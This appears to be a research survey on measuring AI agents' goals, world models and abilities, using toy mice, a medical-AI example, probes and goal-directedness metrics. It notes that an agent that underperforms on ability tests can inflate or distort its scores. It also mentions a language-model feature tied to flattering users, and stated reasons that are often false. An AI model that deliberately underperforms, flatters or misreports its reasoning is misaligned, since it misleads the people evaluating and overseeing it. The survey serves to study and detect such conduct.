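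Copying activations could show where Jiang and colleagues' robots go wrong. A researcher could replace the activations for the object's name and, in a separate test, the later ones that encode where to reach. If only the second change redirected the arm, the robot could reach the requested object but would be failing to turn the object's name into a place to reach for.

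## The same map with different goals: what internal models leave open

An agent that plans works out a policy from a goal and a model of how the world works. Two mice with identical maps of a maze can therefore behave in opposite ways, one using its map to reach the cheese and the other to stay away from it. If we found the map in one mouse's brain, we would know what the mouse was able to do, but not whether it was trying to reach the cheese or avoid it.

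### A map hidden in the policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. Their world model gives the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, whereas the map that Arghal and colleagues decoded showed only where things were.

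The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices, without looking at its activations. For example, the mouse on ice slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so heading right takes it right 75% of the time. Suppose the mouse tries to do whatever we ask. We have it head right 100 times, but first it must press one of two buttons. If it presses the white button, it succeeds by ending up on the right at most 60 times, and if it presses the black one, it succeeds by ending up there more than 60 times. A mouse that knows the ice will press black, because it expects to end up on the right about 75 times. If we repeat the offer with other numbers in place of 60, the mouse should switch to white at about 75, and we can infer the probability from that number.

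Richens and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong such an estimate can be:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability, and n is the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle. δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate, so a δ of 0.1 means it does at least 90% as well as the best policy on every goal of this kind. For the mouse on ice, with a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 if n is 11 and 0.06 if n is 101. Long goals matter more than a high success rate for limiting the error. If an agent can handle 1,001 sub-goals, its error is at most about 0.06 even if it does only a tenth as well as the best policy.

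The limit is less useful for rare events. If the mouse has a 1% chance of falling through the ice, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error could be 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. A generally successful agent's internal model may therefore leave out some unlikely dangers.

There is also an exception for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses optimally, its policy doesn't narrow down any of the probabilities. To get to the right in a single step, the mouse only has to know that heading right works better than heading left, so it makes the same choice whether their chances of success are 90% and 10% or 6% and 5%.

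The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires δ below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent that broke their assumptions. Its environment had 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rules, and the agent failed completely at some goals of every length they tested. The formula guarantees nothing for such an agent, but the recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

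These results show that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent plans with it, as Richens and colleagues point out. A good world model also doesn't guarantee success, because the agent may plan badly or not pursue the goals we set.

### The goals come first

We can recover an agent's model only if we know what the agent is trying to do. Suppose the mouse understands the ice perfectly but confuses "right" with "left" in our instructions. It counts the times it will end up on the left, so it changes buttons at about 25 instead of 75. If we assume that it understood us, we will conclude that it thinks heading right works only 25% of the time. It would make the same choices if it had understood us and did believe that, so we can't tell from its choices alone whether its map or its goal is mistaken.

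Richens and colleagues describe their method as the missing member of a set of three:

| Method | What one must already have | What it works out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and policy | Goal |
| Richens and colleagues' method | Goal and policy | World model |

If an agent does well by the standard of its own beliefs, which may be false, the same procedure recovers the agent's model instead of the true one, but it still needs the goals. A theorem about agents that accept any goal in a large set can't show which goal an agent will pursue when nobody gives it one.

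### Several rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, but many reward functions usually fit even a complete world model and an optimal policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three reasons. First, if an agent values every state equally, any behaviour is optimal. Second, changing the units of reward, or adding the same amount everywhere, doesn't change behaviour. Third, a single environment may not give the agent a choice that would reveal what it values.

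Only the last of these matters much in practice, and experiments can remove it. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square called x. It may value only x, or it may also put a smaller value on a square called y, which it visits when y lies on a shortest path. Its behavior on this grid fits both possibilities, but moving the walls can settle the question because the agent may then have to choose between the two squares. In one arrangement, y is 4 steps away and x is 11, and the agent goes to y. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 20%, and we ignore any rewards along the way, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of what x is worth.

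An experimenter who can rearrange the environment completely needs few experiments. Suppose we want to know how much a mouse values each of 16 places. We first offer it choices between pairs of places, testing all the pairs at once, and keep the winners for the next round. Four rounds find its favourite place, and four more find its least favourite. Then, for each remaining place, we offer a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the favourite and the least favourite. If the mouse is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the favourite, the value of staying is 30% of the way from least favourite to favourite. Each round of gambles halves the range of possible values, so seven rounds measure every place to within 1%. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of places.

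Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls. Each grid had 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the standard methods they tried got the value of some square wrong by more than 5. They found that choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible identified the rewards effectively. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), uses several tasks for the same purpose. It points out that the ambiguity remains even when a person and the learner act together in a single environment.

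All of this assumes that the agent chooses optimally, so more mazes can't by themselves resolve the ambiguity between goals and planning mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. More mazes help once we have some reason to trust our account of how the agent plans.

### Two models of the same patients

Knowing the goal and the behaviour can also leave the world model uncertain. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called X and Y, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works. There are five equally common types of patient, though neither the AI nor an observer can see which type a patient is:

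| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with X | Recovers with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

X works for 40% of patients and Y for 60%, so the AI prefers Y. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4. The data contain no patients of the other three types with that blood pressure, so the AI could have learned either of two models of what happens to them. In Model 1, Y now works for types 3 and 5, and X works for none of the three. In Model 2, X works for all three and Y for none.

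| Situation | X works for | Y works for |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, Model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, Model 2 | 80% | 40% |

An AI with Model 1 will keep choosing Y, and one with Model 2 will switch to X. An observer can't determine which model an AI has from data on patients without the drug, however much of it there is. Both AIs have the goal of helping patients recover, but an observer who had assumed Model 1 and then saw the AI choose X might well conclude that it lacked that goal.

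Sometimes an observer can still rule out a decision. The data show for certain only what happens to patients who already have the new blood pressure. The worst case for Y is that everyone else fails to recover with it, and the best case for X is that everyone else recovers. If Y's worst case is better than X's best case, an AI with this goal won't choose X, whichever model it has:

share of patients at level 1 who recover with Y > 1 − share of patients at level 1 who don't recover with X

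Both are shares of all patients. In the example they are 0.4 and 0.2, so Y's worst case is 0.4 and X's best case is 0.8. The observer therefore can't rule out X, and the reverse comparison doesn't rule out Y either. The observer could rule out X if 90% of patients already had level 1 blood pressure, with 80% of all patients at that level and recovering with Y but only 10% at that level and recovering with X. Y would then work for at least 80% of patients and X for at most 20%. Predictions are generally safer when the new situation resembles what was already common.

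Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. If no alternative passes the test against a decision, some model fits all the observations and makes that decision the best one. Data from additional environments, such as one where doctors had already changed some patients' blood pressure, can narrow the possibilities. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, an observer can't rule anything out.

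The example also assumes we know what the AI values. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned its own notion of health instead of the official one. If nothing connects the two, its past behaviour gives no information about its choices in the new setting. If at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's, its past behaviour still limits what it might choose, but less tightly. The lower bound on Y's advantage over X falls from −0.4 to −0.64, where −1 would mean the data provide no information.

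### Reading goals from the inside

An agent's behaviour may leave both its goals and its internal models uncertain. Rajcic and Søgaard give three reasons to doubt that looking inside the agent will reveal its goals.

Different systems can pursue the same goal in completely different ways. A probe that recognises cheese-seeking in one mouse's brain may be useless on another's, and even a single mouse may have several mechanisms for finding cheese, as Mini and colleagues' maze network seemed to. This is a good argument against a universal goal detector, but a weaker one against studying one system at a time, since researchers can train a new probe for each network. The difficulty is then finding examples to train it on. If a mouse has always wanted cheese, there are no recordings of it wanting something else to compare with.

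Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal depends partly on the agent's surroundings. An astronaut may think she is flying to the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. A therapist may tell a client that what he is really looking for is recognition. A researcher who examined only the astronaut's brain might not find the goal "Venus", but could find "the bright object in the evening sky" and look up which object that is. The agent's own description of its goal is often more useful for predicting its behavior. A mouse that seeks "something yellow" will run to a yellow ball, which we would not expect if we had described its goal as cheese.

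Their third reason is an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. They then tested whether a linear or non-linear classifier could identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Neither did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the choice of classifier may be to blame, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

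The result doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Very different sets of weights can do the same thing. In a linear network with two layers, for example, doubling every weight in the first layer and halving every weight in the second changes no output. A classifier that sees only a list of numbers has to learn to ignore such differences, and if it fails, the information may still be there. If the two tasks call for different answers on some points, running the networks on those points would tell them apart. These networks also only sort points into groups. They don't choose actions to bring anything about, so their "goal" is just the task they trained on.

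Probes of activations avoid much of this problem. They usually compare one network's responses to different inputs, so each number keeps the same role across examples. Xu and Rivera's classifier worked across several networks, but these were all fine-tuned copies of one language model, so their internals were probably still similar. The failure on raw weights is therefore weak evidence against probes of activations, and better evidence that a method developed on one network won't transfer to another trained from scratch.

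Weights still matter, however, because a goal that an agent always has may affect everything it does without changing its activations in a way that a probe could detect. To find such a goal, researchers may have to study how the weights process information, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent.

In one experiment on mice, brain cells tracked how far an animal had progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If so, a researcher could search for a "cheese goal" in the brain of a mouse that reliably finds cheese and not find one. But the progress signal could itself be a clue to the goal, because a researcher could look for the outcomes at which it peaks.

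### Beliefs, desires and what a network does with them

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues for continuing to study the internals of AI systems, because to understand a system we need to know its attitudes, such as belief and desire, and what each attitude is about. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active doesn't show whether the system is representing an instruction to kill humans or one not to. Finding a complete statement isn't enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

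The long-term aim is thought logging, Chalmers's term for a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers uses "goal" in a broad sense that applies even to a thermostat, so the project doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds.

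Philosophers commonly decide what an internal state represents by looking at the information it carries and how the system uses it. A state in a mouse's brain carries information about the cheese if it changes reliably with the cheese's position, and its use is what it makes the mouse do. Probes measure information, so they work well for maps, but a goal shows mainly in how the system uses a state. According to Chalmers, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

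This means internal maps can help identify goals, though only indirectly. Once we know a mouse's map, we no longer have to guess its beliefs and its goal together. We can ask what its moves would achieve if the map were correct. A mouse that walks confidently to an empty corner is probably looking for cheese if its map puts cheese there. Several goals may still fit its behavior, but we can tell them apart by moving the walls or the cheese. Likewise, if researchers could read the medical AI's internal prediction of what the blood pressure drug would do to patients, they could tell Model 1 from Model 2 before anyone took the drug.

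Chalmers admits that current methods are much better at finding beliefs than goals. To train a probe, researchers need examples with known answers. They know where the pieces are on a game board, but they usually have no independent way to know what a system's goals are. Other methods find features without labels, but those features may not represent goals. One such study found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user, but Chalmers points out that the model may flatter people without having flattery as a goal, just as a person can. A model's written reasoning may include its goals, but the reasons it states are often incomplete or false.

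*Goal-Drift Probes* examined the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it did household tasks in a text-based game. Linear probes identified which task the agent was doing with 83.4% accuracy, adjusted for how common each task was. They also predicted three steps ahead whether the agent would fail, scoring 0.989 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These failure predictions were far better than those based on the agent's behaviour, and the probes still did well after the researchers removed information about how many steps had passed.

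Such a warning would be useful whatever the cause of the failure. But a probe trained on success and failure could detect either that the agent has lost track of its objective or that it is stuck on a step it can't do. As with Jiang and colleagues' robots, the agent's instructions name the task, so a probe can identify the task without showing that the agent is still pursuing it. Fomin, David and LeVi report negative results from three attempts to use internal states to predict harmful actions in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*.

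A stricter test would use tasks that begin the same way, such as heating an apple and cooling one. The agent has to fetch the apple for both, so its first moves wouldn't reveal the task to the probe. While the agent was carrying the apple, researchers could change the part of its activations that encodes the task. Suppose an agent told to heat the apple then took it to the fridge, found another route when the way was blocked, and could still locate the microwave. That would be good evidence that the researchers had changed its goal without changing its map.

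## The tests compared on three simple agents

The three mice in the corridor are so simple that we can work out every score by hand. Mouse A sees the cheese but heads for it only 80% of the time. Mouse B always goes where the cheese appears to be but is right only 80% of the time. Mouse C sees the cheese but always walks away from it. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, so a mouse that chose at random would average 0.5.

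MEG measures how predictable a mouse's behavior is if we assume that it wants the cheese. The intention quotient compares the mouse's behavior with the best and worst allowed policies, and GD compares it with what the mouse would do if it fully used its own abilities. Agreement with belief is the share of moves that would be right if the cheese were where the mouse thinks it is, which is the idea behind Arghal and colleagues' decoded maps.

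| Measure | Mouse A | Mouse B | Mouse C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| MEG, using the cheese's true side | 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ = 0.19 | 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ = 0.19 | 0 − ln ½ = 0.69 |
| MEG, using the side the mouse sees | 0.19 | 0 − ln ½ = 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Intention quotient, all policies allowed | (0.8 − 0) ÷ (1 − 0) = 0.8 | (0.8 − 0) ÷ (1 − 0) = 0.8 | (0 − 0) ÷ (1 − 0) = 0 |
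| Intention quotient, only policies the mouse's eyesight allows | 0.8 | (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 1 | 0 |
| GD | (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 | (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 1 | (0 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = −1 |
| Agreement with belief | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

A and B get the same success rate, first MEG score and first quotient because those formulas use only the recorded cheese positions and moves, which look the same for both mice. Their scores differ only in the rows that account for what B can see.

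Once we know where each mouse thinks the cheese is, the scores in those rows all depend on how often it heads there, which is the agreement with belief in the last row. In this corridor, the restricted quotient equals that number, and GD is twice that number, minus one. MEG is highest when the number is 1 or 0, since both make the mouse completely predictable, so C ties with B. With the optional minus sign that MacDermott and colleagues suggest, C would score −0.69. The measures can diverge in larger tasks, but here they differ mainly in where their information about eyesight comes from.

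Mouse A's partly random choices also raise a practical problem. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define the quotient for policies without randomness and note that researchers may have to watch many decisions to estimate the probabilities for other policies. Over 100 trials, A's observed success rate would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. About 9% of the time, it would be below 75%, the driving study's threshold for evidence of intentional behaviour.

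### A careless eyesight test

Suppose researchers test eyesight by showing a mouse some cheese behind glass and giving it a drop of water if it presses the lever on the same side as the cheese. B gets 80% right. A could get 100%, but if it is as half-hearted here as in the corridor, it also gets 80%. A's GD then rises from 0.6 to (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5), or 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small subtasks need less goal-directedness than whole tasks, but if A tries only a little harder on the subtask and gets 90% right, its GD is still too high, at 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75.

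Using the same test to restrict the intention quotient would also be misleading. The test would suggest that A could get the cheese between 20% and 80% of the time, so A's quotient would rise from 0.8 to 1. Both measures would then suggest that A was doing its best, but their agreement would not be further evidence of this, because both would rely on the same faulty test.

Mouse C could distort its score even more. If it deliberately got only 60% right in the eyesight test, its GD would be (0 − 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5), or −5. This should alert the researchers, since a mouse that could tell the correct side only 60% of the time couldn't avoid the cheese every time. If C got every answer wrong, its GD would be (0 − 0.5) ÷ (0 − 0.5), or 1, a perfect score even though it never gets the cheese. This should also alert the researchers, since a mouse must be able to see which side is right to get every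 answer wrong.

Even an honest test needs many trials. If B's success rate and eyesight score each come from 100 trials and are off by 4 percentage points in opposite directions, its GD could come out as either 0.26 ÷ 0.34 = 0.76 or 0.34 ÷ 0.26 = 1.31.

### A probe that misreads the mouse

Reading a mouse's belief from its brain avoids the eyesight test but introduces other errors. Suppose a probe reports the wrong side in 10% of trials, at random. A then appears to follow its belief in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of trials, where the second term counts turns against its belief that happen to match a misreading. B's agreement falls from 100% to 90%, so it seems to act against its belief occasionally although its behaviour hasn't changed, and C's rises from 0% to 10%. Errors like these could help explain why GPT-OSS-20B's moves fit its decoded map less well than the real grid.

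One sign of a faulty probe is that many moves look wrong on the map but are right in reality. In 100 trials, this probe would make 10 of B's moves look like mistakes, but 8 of those (80%) would get the cheese. It would make 26 of A's moves look like mistakes, and 8 of those (31%) would get the cheese. Arghal and colleagues report that for GPT-OSS-20B, this share was 86.6% on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest, so many of its apparent mistakes came from errors in the map. But we can't tell from these shares whether the model is more like A or B, because a worse probe would raise A's share too. If the probe misread 30% of trials, A's share would be 63%.

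Errors that aren't random can do more harm. A probe trained to find the cheese's real position could get it right 80% of the time on A's brain just by detecting which way A was about to go. Judging by the probe's output, A would then always head for where it thinks the cheese is, and the probe's 80% accuracy would look like evidence of poor eyesight, so we could not tell A from B.

Even a perfect probe couldn't tell C from a mouse that always gets the cheese, because their maps are the same.

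Editing the map could distinguish all three mice. If researchers made each mouse believe that the cheese was on the left, A would go left 80% of the time, B always and C never. Such edits have worked in Sokoban, but Bush and colleagues first had to guess which concepts the agent used. An edit might also change a mouse's move just by disrupting its brain, which researchers can check for by making edits that should leave the move unchanged. When Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, its move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

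### Brighter cheese and real rats

We can also put a lamp over the cheese, which requires no access to the brain. If the light lets B see the correct side 95% of the time, its success rate rises from 80% to 95%. A could already see the cheese, so its success rate should stay at 80%.

Experiments on perception use similar reasoning. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) had 17 rats judge whether a series of clicks or flashes came faster or slower than 12.5 times per second. Errors from noisy senses, like B's, become rarer as the rate moves away from this boundary. Lapses, like A's errors, remain even on the easiest trials. The lapse rates for fast and slow series added up to an average of 0.17 for flashes and 0.21 for clicks. On the same scale, A would score 0.4, or 0.2 for each side of the corridor.

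The rats' lapse score fell to 0.06 when they got matching clicks and flashes together, possibly because the double signal held their attention better. To test this, the researchers added trials in which the flashes came at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to be useful. These trials should have held the rats' attention equally well, but the rats lapsed more often on them than on the matching trials. This suggests that the lapses weren't just due to inattention or lack of effort.

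Pisupati and colleagues found that exploration explained the results better. When the rats were less sure what each response was worth, they more often tried the one that seemed worse. Changing the reward for one response affected only the lapses associated with that response, as this explanation predicts.

A's wrong turns might likewise be checks on whether there is ever cheese at the other end. This wastes cheese if the visible piece is always the only one, but A may not know that. The rats also show that the lamp isn't a perfect test, because better evidence can reduce lapses as well as errors of perception. If the lamp doesn't help A, we can rule out poor eyesight but not every other limitation, such as legs that sometimes turn the wrong way. We could then offer a bigger piece of cheese. If A's success rate rose, it must have had some ability it wasn't using.

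### Three explanations for Mouse C

C's GD of −1 means that it reliably misses the cheese. The score doesn't distinguish between C disliking cheese and, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue is possible, C wanting it and always choosing the worst way to get it. Suppose cheese is worth either +1 or −1 to C, and having none is worth 0. Compared with the right choice, giving C the cheese loses 1 if C dislikes it, and withholding the cheese loses 1 if C wants it. Tossing a coin loses 0.5 on average in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that if the reward function could be anything, every policy risks losing at least half as much as the worst possible choice.

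C might also have a habit of walking away from cheese, whatever the result. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a test for habits in which food arrived every 20 seconds, but pressing a lever restarted the wait. Mice with two days of training on the final reward schedule pressed less, while mice with seven days kept pressing more and got less food. The seven-day mice also pressed just as much for a flavour they had recently drunk their fill of. Inhibiting a brain region involved in habits made heavily trained mice respond to both changes, which suggests that they were still able to adapt.

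A similar test in the corridor would give C the cheese only if C walks away from it. If C has a fixed habit, it will keep walking away. If it dislikes cheese and understands the new rule, it will walk towards the cheese. But it will do the same if it wants cheese and always chooses the worst way to get it, so this test can identify a habit but can't separate the other two explanations.

### What each test needs

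| Test | What it needs | How it accounts for ability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | A known goal | It doesn't | Mistakes inability for indifference |
| MEG | A known goal or a set of candidates, and an environment in which to run other policies | Only if the model includes what the agent perceives | Gives less able agents low scores, and seekers and avoiders the same score |
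| Intention quotient | A known event, the agent's policy and an accurate model of the environment | Compares the agent only with policies it could carry out | Mistakes poor senses for weak intention if the comparison is too broad |
| GD | A known goal and a task that splits into subtasks | Tests the agent on each subtask | Too high if the agent holds back on subtasks, too low if the tests miss an ability |
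| Inferring a goal from failed plans | Candidate goals, a model of the environment and an assumption about how the agent plans | Builds limits into the assumed planner | Infers the wrong goal from the wrong planner |
| Spoiling the reward | A known reward that researchers can make less attractive | Compares the same animal with and without the change | Mistakes ignorance of the change for habit |
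| Making the task easier | A known goal and a change that helps with one suspected limitation | Checks whether success improves | The change may also affect attention or exploration |
| Agreement with decoded belief | A known goal, a model of the environment and access to internals | Judges moves by the agent's own map | Mistakes the probe's errors for the agent's |
| Editing a belief or plan | Access to internals and a good guess about what they represent | Changes the agent's information directly | The edit may miss the relevant activations or disrupt others |

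To separate A from B, a test needs information about their ability beyond their success on the original task. Spoiling the reward would probably not provide it. If both mice ate cheese until they no longer cared about it, both success rates might fall to 50%. We would learn that both had been walking towards the cheese because they wanted it, but not that A could have found it more often.

It helps to combine tests that use different sources of evidence about ability. Suppose A were careless in the eyesight test. If brighter cheese improved neither its eyesight score nor its success in the corridor, we would have reason to doubt that poor eyesight was the problem. A probe that read the cheese's true position from A's brain in nearly every trial would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the information reached A's brain even when A went the wrong way.
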